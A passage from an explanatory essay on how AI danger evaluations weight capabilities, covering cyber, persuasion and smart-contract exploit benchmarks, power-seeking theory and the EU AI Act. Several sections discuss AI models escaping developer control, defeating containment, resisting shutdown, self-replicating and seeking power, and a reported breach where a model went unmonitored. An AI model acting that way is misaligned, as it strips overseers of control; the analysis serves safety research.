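These are sensible ways to divide up a company's work, but they don't establish that the listed domains carry the most expected harm. That would require comparing them with the domains left out, which none of the three frameworks does. Anthropic has moved some way towards such a comparison since SaferAI's study. Its policy now requires regular risk reports that state the criteria for choosing which threats to assess.

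Company frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Legislators may therefore copy any gap in a company's list of capabilities.

### AI research and cyber operations

Automated AI research is dangerous mainly because it could feed on itself. If AI systems can do the work of the people who improve them, progress may speed up and produce still better AI researchers. Shah and colleagues consider this loop plausible and warn that it would leave very little time to notice and fix problems. Anthropic singles out AI research because the loop could quickly bring on all the other threats on its list. AI research is also easier to assess than automated research in energy, robotics or weapons, which the same threshold covers in principle. The tests give models engineering problems from AI laboratories, such as making a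 training program run faster, but the thresholds mostly refer to the companies' own experience. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI research by AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress. Google DeepMind also considers its own pace of work, because it believes outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into AI research than it does.

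The number of skilled attackers limits how many serious cyberattacks happen. A model that can carry out a whole operation removes that limit, so a small group could attack hospitals, banks and power companies at the same time. A model at OpenAI's Critical level might let a single person break into military or industrial systems. Typical tests ask a model to find a flaw in a piece of software and write a working exploit, or to take over a simulated company network from start to finish. A model that can act alone for long periods and defeat the software meant to contain it could also stop its developer from tracking any other risk. The Hugging Face breach was a small real example. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

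### Resource acquisition and tests scored in money

A model that can acquire money could pay for computing power, laboratory equipment and people's labour. If it escaped its developer's control, it would need money to keep copies of itself running, and criminals could use a model's earnings to finance attacks. Acquiring resources doesn't kill anyone directly, so nearly all its risk weight comes from the skills it complements. OpenAI includes resource acquisition in a research category with a model's ability to replicate itself and resist shutdown. That category excludes anything that relies on a tracked capability, so theft by hacking would count as a cyber risk. None of the four lists gives resource acquisition its own threshold.

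Theft from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, is unusually easy to score because the result is a sum of money. In *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025), researchers working with Anthropic tested models on 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an AI agent received a simulated copy of the blockchain as it stood before the attack and had an hour to write a program that took the money. The score was the value of what it took. Ten models together succeeded on 207 contracts, with simulated thefts of $550 million.

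Many of those attacks were public before the models were trained, so the training data may have included them. The researchers therefore looked separately at 34 contracts exploited after March 2025. Three models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) together exploited 19 of them, for up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from one contract, about three quarters of the total. GPT-5 exploited the same flaw but took only $1.1 million because it searched less thoroughly for other places where the flaw could be used. A pass-or-fail test would have given the two models the same score on this contract.

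The same researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's run cost $3,476, so an attacker would have barely made a profit. These results are for models from late 2025, and such attacks become more profitable as models get better or cheaper to run.

Other tests measure lawful income. *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,488 real freelance programming jobs worth $1 million in total. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed jobs worth just over $400,000. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for a human, but its worst run ended with $476. In failed runs, models made mistakes they never recovered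 from, such as misreading a delivery date.

Scoring tests in dollars addresses one problem with combining them, since a dollar earned by programming buys as much computing power as a dollar stolen from a smart contract. But the score doesn't measure harm, which depends on what else the thief can do, and the amounts vary with cryptocurrency prices and what the victims held. The tests also leave out what an escaped model would have to do next, such as using stolen coins to rent servers while investigators were looking for it.

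### How persuasive are the models?

Persuasion could do large-scale damage if one actor used AI to hold millions of personal conversations at once. That actor might try to swing an election, turn people against a vaccine during an epidemic, or win over officials who control something dangerous. Researchers usually measure a model's persuasiveness by asking people how much they agree with a statement, having them talk to a model that argues for one side, and then asking again. A control group skips the conversation.

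The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. They ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. When they combined the most persuasive techniques, a conversation shifted people's views by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26.1 points among those who disagreed at first. A month later, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained.

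Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Other changes had smaller effects. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. With special training, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

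Opinions about candidates in a well-known race were harder to change. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to a model before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger effect was roughly four times that of political video advertisements tested in earlier studies. In experiments in Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points.

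These are large effects for a single conversation, but the participants had agreed to talk to a model and were paid for it. A real campaign must first get people's attention. If it drew one voter in a hundred into such a conversation and moved each by 4 points, the average shift across the electorate would be 0.04 points, which could decide only an extremely close election. A popular chatbot that slanted its answers would already have an audience, since people come to it with their questions. The same persuasive skill therefore deserves much more weight in a popular chatbot than in a campaign that has to find its audience.

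### Why the lists disagree about persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025. OpenAI said it dropped the category because the risks do not meet the framework's criteria, which require severe harm as defined above, and because many of them need society-wide solutions. It still prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, investigates influence operations, and supports laws on labelling the origin of AI content. Google DeepMind has added harmful manipulation to its list, and the EU Code requires signatories to assess it.

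Differences in how easily capabilities can be measured explain little of this disagreement. Google DeepMind calls research on severe harm from manipulation "nascent" and its own threshold exploratory, but according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative said it had developed new tests with human participants. The experiments above suggest that persuasion is, if anything, easier to measure than the ability to help build a biological weapon, which testers have to assess using safe substitutes. Nobody has measured the risk weight, which is how much more catastrophic harm follows when a model moves opinions by ten points instead of five.

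Severity matters more, and much of the dispute is about what counts as harm. OpenAI's definition covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A manipulated election might cause none of these on the required scale and still do lasting damage to a country's political institutions, which EU law counts as harm. Persuasion is also less likely to meet OpenAI's fifth criterion, because opinions change gradually and people can argue back. Google DeepMind seems to agree on these points. It recommends only moderate protection against theft for highly manipulative models, since the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. It treats this as a reason to give manipulation less weight, whereas OpenAI's criteria only determine whether a capability qualifies.

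OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* argues that many manipulation risks call for monitoring after release more than for tests before it. This has some merit, because one persuasive conversation looks much like any other argument, and an influence operation may become visible only when investigators compare many accounts. But a company can monitor only the models it runs itself, and Hackenburg and colleagues obtained strong effects from a small model that anyone can download and retrain. A capability also adds the same amount of harm regardless of who should respond to the risk. Perhaps a persuasion score should not decide whether OpenAI releases a model, but governments and election authorities would still have a use for it.

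OpenAI has since put manipulation back on one of its lists to meet Californian and EU requirements. The governance framework it published in May (OpenAI, 2026) covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. For the other three, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm and has defined three tiers of capability. It is still developing a way to assess manipulation and has set no tiers for it, so it has not yet committed to act at any level of persuasive skill.

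## The argument that general capability is itself the danger

All four lists are based on the assumption that a few capabilities matter far more than the rest. On an older view, looking for special capabilities is a mistake, and a danger score should simply measure general capability, because a system that is good at reaching many kinds of goals is also good at gaining power, whatever its developers built it for.

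### Why different goals call for the same means

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would resist changes to their goals, and that such systems would also tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that some means are useful for so many final goals that intelligent agents with very different goals would probably pursue them. His examples are survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running and controls more computers, so it has a reason to remove people who might switch it off.

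Bostrom combined this with the *orthogonality thesis*, according to which almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both theses are true, we can have reason to worry about a system without knowing its goals. The abilities that would help it gain power, such as planning, learning and understanding people, also help with nearly everything else.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to foresee how the harm would happen. Risk weights are only as good as the threat models behind them, and SaferAI found that most companies hardly look for unknown risks. A general capability score would rise even if the danger came by a route no analyst had imagined. If the argument is right, a system's test scores would matter for estimating expected harm only as measures of its general ability, so evaluators would weight tasks by how precisely they measure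 that ability. A good mathematics test might then deserve more weight than a hacking test.

Getting from instrumental convergence to this conclusion takes at least five premises:

1. Capable systems will have goals and act on them over long periods.
2. Most goals would lead such a system to seek power on a catastrophic scale.
3. Developers cannot reliably train this tendency away before release.
4. General ability is enough to gain that much power against opposition.
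5. A general score measures that ability.

Instrumental convergence supports only the second premise. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a version of instrumental convergence but notes that an argument for catastrophe also needs premises much like the third and fourth. He is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

### Power as an average over goals

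Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the second premise a mathematical form. They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measured it as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)], averaged over goals R drawn from D

- s is the agent's current situation, called its state.
- R is a reward function, which gives every state a number and stands for a goal.
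- D is a probability distribution over reward functions.
- γ is the discount rate, between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its face value, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient.
- V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that a perfect player with goal R would collect from s onwards.
- E is the average over the goals.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average per step.

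A hypothetical robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a workshop with two benches, A and B, and stay at either for as long as it likes. We don't know its goal, so we draw the rewards for Off, A and B at random between 0 and 1. If it switches off, it receives the reward for Off forever, which averages 1/2, so Off has a POWER of 1/2. In the workshop it can settle at the better bench, and the larger of two random draws averages 2/3, so the workshop has a POWER of 2/3. Turner and colleagues get the same two values for a similar pair of states in their example.

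The workshop is also the better choice for most goals. If the robot is patient, only where it ends up matters. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to Off, bench A and bench B in six ways. Off gets the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the robot does best by staying on. With 99 benches instead of two, switching off would be best for only one goal in a hundred.

The theorems generalise this by swapping rewards between states. If a goal makes Off best, swapping the rewards for Off and a bench produces a goal that favours the workshop. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the rearrangements of a goal, which the state with fewer options can never win. They apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leaves the player in a single "game over" state. Most reward functions favour staying alive, though few resemble the game's real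 scoring rules.

POWER assumes that the agent plays perfectly, so it leaves out differences in ability. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues instead consider an agent that uses the best strategy it knows. Their example has five possible endings, with rewards that are again random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that acts at random gets 1/2 on average, one that can choose among three of the endings gets 3/4, and one that can choose among all five gets 5/6. The world and the goals are the same in all three cases, so the increase comes only from skill. This is probably the clearest formal support for the claim that general capability is power.

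### The choice of weights returns

Averaging over goals requires a weight for each one, just as averaging over tasks does. Suppose one robot in five has the sole goal of being off, so that Off has a reward of 1 and the benches have 0, and the other four have random goals as before. The POWER of Off rises to 0.60 and that of the workshop falls to 0.53. The two are equal when one robot in seven has the goal of being off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the distribution of goals, and that a distribution concentrated on the shutdown state gives that state the most POWER.

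Counting the rearrangements that favor power-seeking avoids choosing a distribution, but only by giving every rearrangement equal weight. Developers don't pick goals by shuffling rewards among states. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The theorem's predictions also depend on how finely we divide the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland offered the robot 100 slightly different dreams, 100 goals out of 102 would have a dream as their best ending, and the theorem would predict that most robots enter Dreamland. If that prediction is right, the danger is easy to remove.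 If it is wrong because a sensible robot would treat the dreams as much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what robots will pursue. A benchmark designer who splits one task into a hundred near-copies distorts the average score in the same way.

Even with an agreed distribution over goals, POWER does not measure harm, because it counts the ability to achieve a harmless goal as much as the ability to achieve a murderous one. Universal intelligence, which weights tasks by their simplicity, has the same limitation. To measure danger with POWER, we would have to weight each goal by how much harm achieving it would cause, which is a form of risk weighting.

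### Would capable systems seek power?

Something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because it would take time and he would probably fail. A superintelligent system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by amassing resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

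Gallow then asks what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. If the agent makes only one choice, between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. If it has more options or makes a series of choices, he finds that it tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance and acts that allow more choices later, and that in many situations it tends to keep its desires as they are. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or greater intelligence.

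The bias towards later choices agrees with the workshop example, but Gallow shows that it can conflict with survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing opens up more choices, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

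Tarsney accepts part of this criticism but argues that the core of the argument is still useful. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and the probabilities it can give them. If one option leaves open everything that another does and more, an agent with a randomly chosen goal is more likely than not to prefer the first. If an option widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, an agent with almost any goal will prefer it and accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a destroyed system can no longer influence anything.

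Real options are rarely so easy to rank, since most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that we often cannot rank options by power unless we know the agent's goals. He adds that instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, greater capability could make a system more inclined to seek power as well as better at getting it. Danger might then barely change over most of a capability scale and rise steeply near the top, so a ten-point gain there would add much more danger than the same gain lower down.

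Thorstad questions whether AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Money helps most people with most of their goals, yet few rob banks and very few want to rule the world, partly because they also care about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would care so little about such things that they would permanently disempower humanity to gain power. Thorstad doubts that training errors would be this extreme. One simple agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests, but he thinks a model trained on most of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake. He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds.

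That refusal in a chat is weak evidence, because a model can know that an act is wrong and still do it in the middle of a long task. But Thorstad is right about the burden of proof. The bank example shows that usefulness alone doesn't make an agent ruthless, so the argument for catastrophe depends heavily on the third premise, that developers cannot reliably make systems care about the right things.

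Even goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require it, because an agent that abandons a goal is not thereby failing to pursue a goal it has. One reply in the paper's LessWrong discussion was that developers will probably build systems that want to keep their goals, since people are roughly like that and current systems seem a bit like that too. This seems a fair answer, but it relies on a prediction about what developers will build rather than on the logic of goals alone.

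### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorems of Turner and colleagues describe agents that always make the best possible choice. They caution that learned behaviour is rarely optimal, that many real tasks hide part of the situation from the agent, and that the results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. In a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimal choice. They consider procedures ranging from optimal to random, and find that the result depends on whether changing a procedure's goal or some other setting can redirect it towards different outcomes. If so, most settings still lead it towards the larger set of outcomes.

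This answers the objection that no real system is optimal, but not a harder one that Turner has since raised against his own work. The theorems treat reward as the agent's goal, whereas in training it is a signal that a learning algorithm uses to adjust a network, which may or may not come to have reward as its goal. Counting the possible reward functions is therefore weak evidence about which goals training will produce. Counting also fails elsewhere in machine learning. Far more functions fit a set of examples by memorising them than by capturing the rule behind them, yet trained networks often learn the rule, because training does not choose among functions at random.

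None of this shows that trained systems are safe. Training might favour power-seeking more strongly than a random draw would, for instance if it rewards success on long tasks where extra resources help. To find out, researchers would have to study the systems themselves, not just measure their capabilities.

### Could they gain it?

A system that wanted power might still fail to get it. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the usual reason for expecting success, which is that far greater intelligence would make power and resources more available to AI systems than to people. This is plausible for a system that is much better than people at everything relevant, and for such a system it hardly matters how the capability tests are weighted.

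Unlike the robot in the workshop, anyone trying to take over a country would have many opponents, some with capable AI systems of their own. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources in ways that leave others with less, but write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. On some definitions of power, one agent can gain it without another losing any. Gallow also points out that people may be useful to a system as well as a threat to it.

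Success would also depend on particular skills. An escaped model might have to defeat its developer's security, pay for computers and persuade people to help it. If it needed all three, the weakest skill would have the largest risk weight. Identifying that skill requires a threat model of how a takeover could happen, which the argument from general capability was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What a benchmark average can show

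A benchmark average is weak evidence of a system's goals. The orthogonality thesis itself implies this, because it holds that a given level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Defenders of the argument can reply that if nearly all goals lead to power-seeking, a system's danger depends mainly on its ability. But if careful training can produce systems that don't seek power, two models with the same score may pose very different risks, and only tests of propensity could tell them apart.

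An average is better evidence of whether a system could gain power, but it is still indirect. General ability in Bostrom's sense includes carrying out long plans, handling unfamiliar situations and dealing with people who resist, whereas benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade. High marks on these tasks may go together with the ability to gain power, but that depends on how closely different skills rise together in real models, which no theorem about ideal agents can establish.

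### When the danger comes from people

The argument applies most directly to systems that pursue goals of their own. In cases of misuse, a person supplies the goal, so the risk doesn't depend on whether the system would seek power by itself. General capability still matters, because a more capable assistant can help with more tasks, including the many ordinary steps in a crime. But someone planning an attack with a pathogen has one purpose, and a system's average performance across all tasks can be a poor guide to what that person could do with it.

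Expected harm could rise enormously while POWER, which is an average over possible goals, hardly changed. Suppose a person can bring about any of 99 outcomes, all with random rewards, and a new tool adds one more, an epidemic. The person's POWER rises from 0.9900 to 0.9901. The tool lets somebody who wants an epidemic above all else cause one, but it is nearly worthless to everyone else.

The argument has a serious gap because it does not account for narrow tools. A model that could only design pathogens would not need a goal of its own to be dangerous, and that skill would barely raise its general score. The small model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to persuade is a milder example. A general score would rank it far below GPT-4o and would not show that it had caught up in persuasion.

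### General capability as a legal trigger

The EU's AI Act uses general capability to decide which models face its strictest rules. *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model it judges to have equivalent capabilities or impact.

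In the European Commission's *Recital 111*, lawmakers wrote that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The pathogen designer would therefore pose no systemic risk in this sense, however much harm it could do.

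Training compute is a crude measure of ability and an even less accurate measure of danger, but it has practical advantages. Developers have to reserve computing power long before they have a finished model to test, so they can tell early whether the model will exceed a compute threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* gives this as a reason for requiring developers to notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold. Compute also stays the same even if a model underperforms on a test. However, better algorithms produce more ability from the same compute, so more capable models fall below a fixed threshold each year. The lawmakers foresaw this, and Recital 111 calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with benchmarks.

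The law treats general capability as only part of the danger. According to the accounting firm EY (2025), a developer may argue that its model's specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk, despite its high capabilities. Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, the Code of Practice directs its signatories to particular dangers, such as weapons and cyberattack. The law thus uses general capability to select models for close scrutiny and specific risks to determine what that scrutiny covers. This is sensible because testing every small model for every danger would cost too much. But a small model trained for a single dangerous task could easily stay below 10²⁵ operations, in which case the presumption would not bring it to the regulator's attention.

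## How well general scores predict dangerous capabilities

Researchers can use test results from hundreds of models to measure how closely dangerous skills rise with ordinary ones. The answer depends a good deal on whether they compare models built years apart or at about the same time.

### Finding a general factor

Psychologists developed *factor analysis* to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To apply it to AI, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and calculate how strongly each pair of columns correlates. They assume that each score depends partly on a hidden general ability and partly on factors specific to the benchmark. They then estimate the hidden ability that best accounts for the correlations.

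Each benchmark has a *loading*, which is its correlation with the hidden general ability. If a mathematics test has a loading of 0.9, a coding test has a loading of 0.8, and the tests share nothing else, their scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the real correlation is much higher, the tests share something besides general ability, and the analysis may need a second factor.

Principal component analysis is a related method that finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores along which models differ most. Researchers often report the share of total variation that this sum captures. If every pair of n benchmarks correlates at r, that share is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, or about 81% for twelve benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79. Reporting a "dominant factor" is therefore mostly another way of saying that the benchmarks are highly correlated, so any doubt about the correlations also applies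 to the factor.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Real tables of results have many gaps, because no model takes every test and old tests become too easy for new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to put models on one scale even if they never took the same test. The research group Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The core is a logistic curve:

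predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, the number that the index reports.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope. It is high if the questions are all about equally hard, so that models go quickly from failing most of them to passing most of them.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50% and one at 160 should score 73%. With a slope of 0.3, the model at 160 should score 95%. Ho and colleagues fitted capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

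The ECI gives more weight to benchmarks that are more informative about general capability. A test that every model passes has almost no influence, and a hacking test counts only as far as it helps place a model on the common scale. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

Ho and colleagues concede that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. Their prediction errors show that models specialise to some extent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

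### Evidence for one dominant factor

Epoch AI has compared its benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 for all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another coding test does.

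In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found an even stronger pattern on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of July 2026. The first principal component captured 79.4% of the variation across the 96 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) that had results on all twelve benchmarks. Benchmarks of professional work correlated almost as closely with academic tests as with one another.

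In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They extracted a general score from twelve ordinary benchmarks, none of which tests a dangerous capability, and compared it with the results of 26 chat models on safety tests. One of these tests was WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. They inverted the WMDP results so that higher scores meant "safer". The inverted scores correlated with general capability at −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for computer security, so more capable models tended to have more hazardous knowledge.

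For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. General capability predicted hazardous knowledge about as well as one of these exams predicts the other. This is good evidence for the general-capability view, but answering questions about pathogens is much easier than helping someone grow them. The models are also old and varied widely in size. The smallest had about half a billion parameters, and Llama-3 70B had 140 times as many.

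### Why models of the same age matter more

Almost any two tests will rank models in a similar order if the models differ widely in ability. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time-horizon test, which has results for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests.

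Suppose progress over time accounts for three quarters of the variation in models' chemistry scores and three quarters of the variation in their hacking scores, and the remaining variation in one is unrelated to the remaining variation in the other. The two tests will correlate at 0.75, close to Epoch's median. But among models released on the same day, chemistry scores won't help predict hacking scores.

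Zhu tried to remove this effect by adjusting every benchmark for release date, which accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor (R² = 0.505). After the adjustment, the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points just missed Zhu's preset threshold of 15 for a substantial effect, and its size is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, the drop was 24 points. A general factor remains in either case, so models released around the same time differ in overall ability, though probably less uniformly than the raw correlations suggest.

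Zhu also predicted each benchmark from the other eleven. For the four tests of professional work, a simple average of the other eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The extra factors helped only with linear prediction methods, but methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result. A single index therefore misses only a little of the structure, at least in ordinary skills.

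Most safety decisions concern a new model and its contemporaries. A developer can tell without an index that this year's model is better at hacking than one from 2022, but it needs to know whether the new model is much better at hacking than its general score implies. Such a model could cross a capability threshold before anyone expected it to. Even with a correlation of 0.875, a model's hazardous knowledge could be well above what its general score implies. If we treat it as an ordinary correlation, the standard deviation of hazardous knowledge among models with the same general score would still be 48% of the standard deviation among all models (the square root of 1 − 0.875²).

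### The Cyber index

Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, the first two keep the test difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate each model's capability using only that field's tests. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index is better at mathematics than its overall performance suggests, and a safety evaluator needs the same comparison for hacking.

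The general ECI contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so it reflects hacking ability only through its correlation with other skills. It would barely change if a developer removed only hacking ability from a model. Epoch therefore used a different procedure for cybersecurity, adding 34 cyber benchmarks and estimating all the benchmarks together. Because Epoch scales each domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, the Cyber index can show a sudden jump, but not whether hacking improves faster than other skills over the years.

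Such a jump occurred in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that the model was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Both figures assume that the earlier trend was a straight line, but other assumptions are also reasonable. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares several, including a line with a bend in it and an exponential curve.

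The choice of tests affected the result here too. Both models scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, so they looked about equal until newer, harder tests of exploit development showed a difference. Even a cyber index can hide a large difference between two skills that an attacker needs, finding flaws and developing exploits. Most of the benchmarks in this index measure exploit development, and Epoch found much less evidence of a leap in finding flaws, which earlier models already did well. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

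Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend on general measures as well as in hacking, so its lead in hacking doesn't show that it is better at hacking than its general score implies. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates, from a chart of Anthropic's own general index, a gain of about 8 points between Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's models had previously taken about six months to gain that much, so the new model was roughly four months ahead of the trend, which is within the interval for its lead in hacking. The jump in hacking may have been part of a general jump, and a general score that included this model would have given some warning of it.

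### Growth rates in hacking and software work

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in its tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the best models' time horizons on cyber tasks have doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software engineering.

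At these rates, time horizons grow about sixfold a year in hacking and sevenfold in software work. The difference is too small to mean much, since AISI's estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model is left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did far better than the cyber trend predicted. AISI could not say by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them, even with a tight limit on how much text they could process.

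The similar growth rates support the view that hacking ability rises with general ability. General scores also predict METR's time horizons well. Ho and colleagues' index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of those horizons, and when Epoch launched the ECI, it found that a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. But hacking and software engineering are closely related, so similar progress in the two is weak evidence about abilities such as growing viruses or changing people's political views. Overlap between the tests may also explain some of the agreement. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's general index may correlate well with METR's results because both rely heavily on coding tasks that models do on their own.

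### Two models with equal scores

The most direct test is to take two models that score the same on one set of tasks and compare them on a more dangerous set. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes close to this in its study of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It uses 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as taking apart a program to see how it works. It also uses simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack step by step.

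On the narrow tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from 4 months earlier. In a 32-step attack simulation, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly 7 months older. The two results differed more for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was comparable to Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse in the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model. Anyone relying on the narrow scores would have considered V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 about equally dangerous.

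AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not keep to a plan for long enough. In the second case, the model would lack a general ability that short tests fail to measure, and a general index with more long tasks might have predicted the difference. Epoch also suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more closely to popular benchmarks. If so, equal scores do not mean equal ability even in ordinary work.

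### Ruling out danger with a general index

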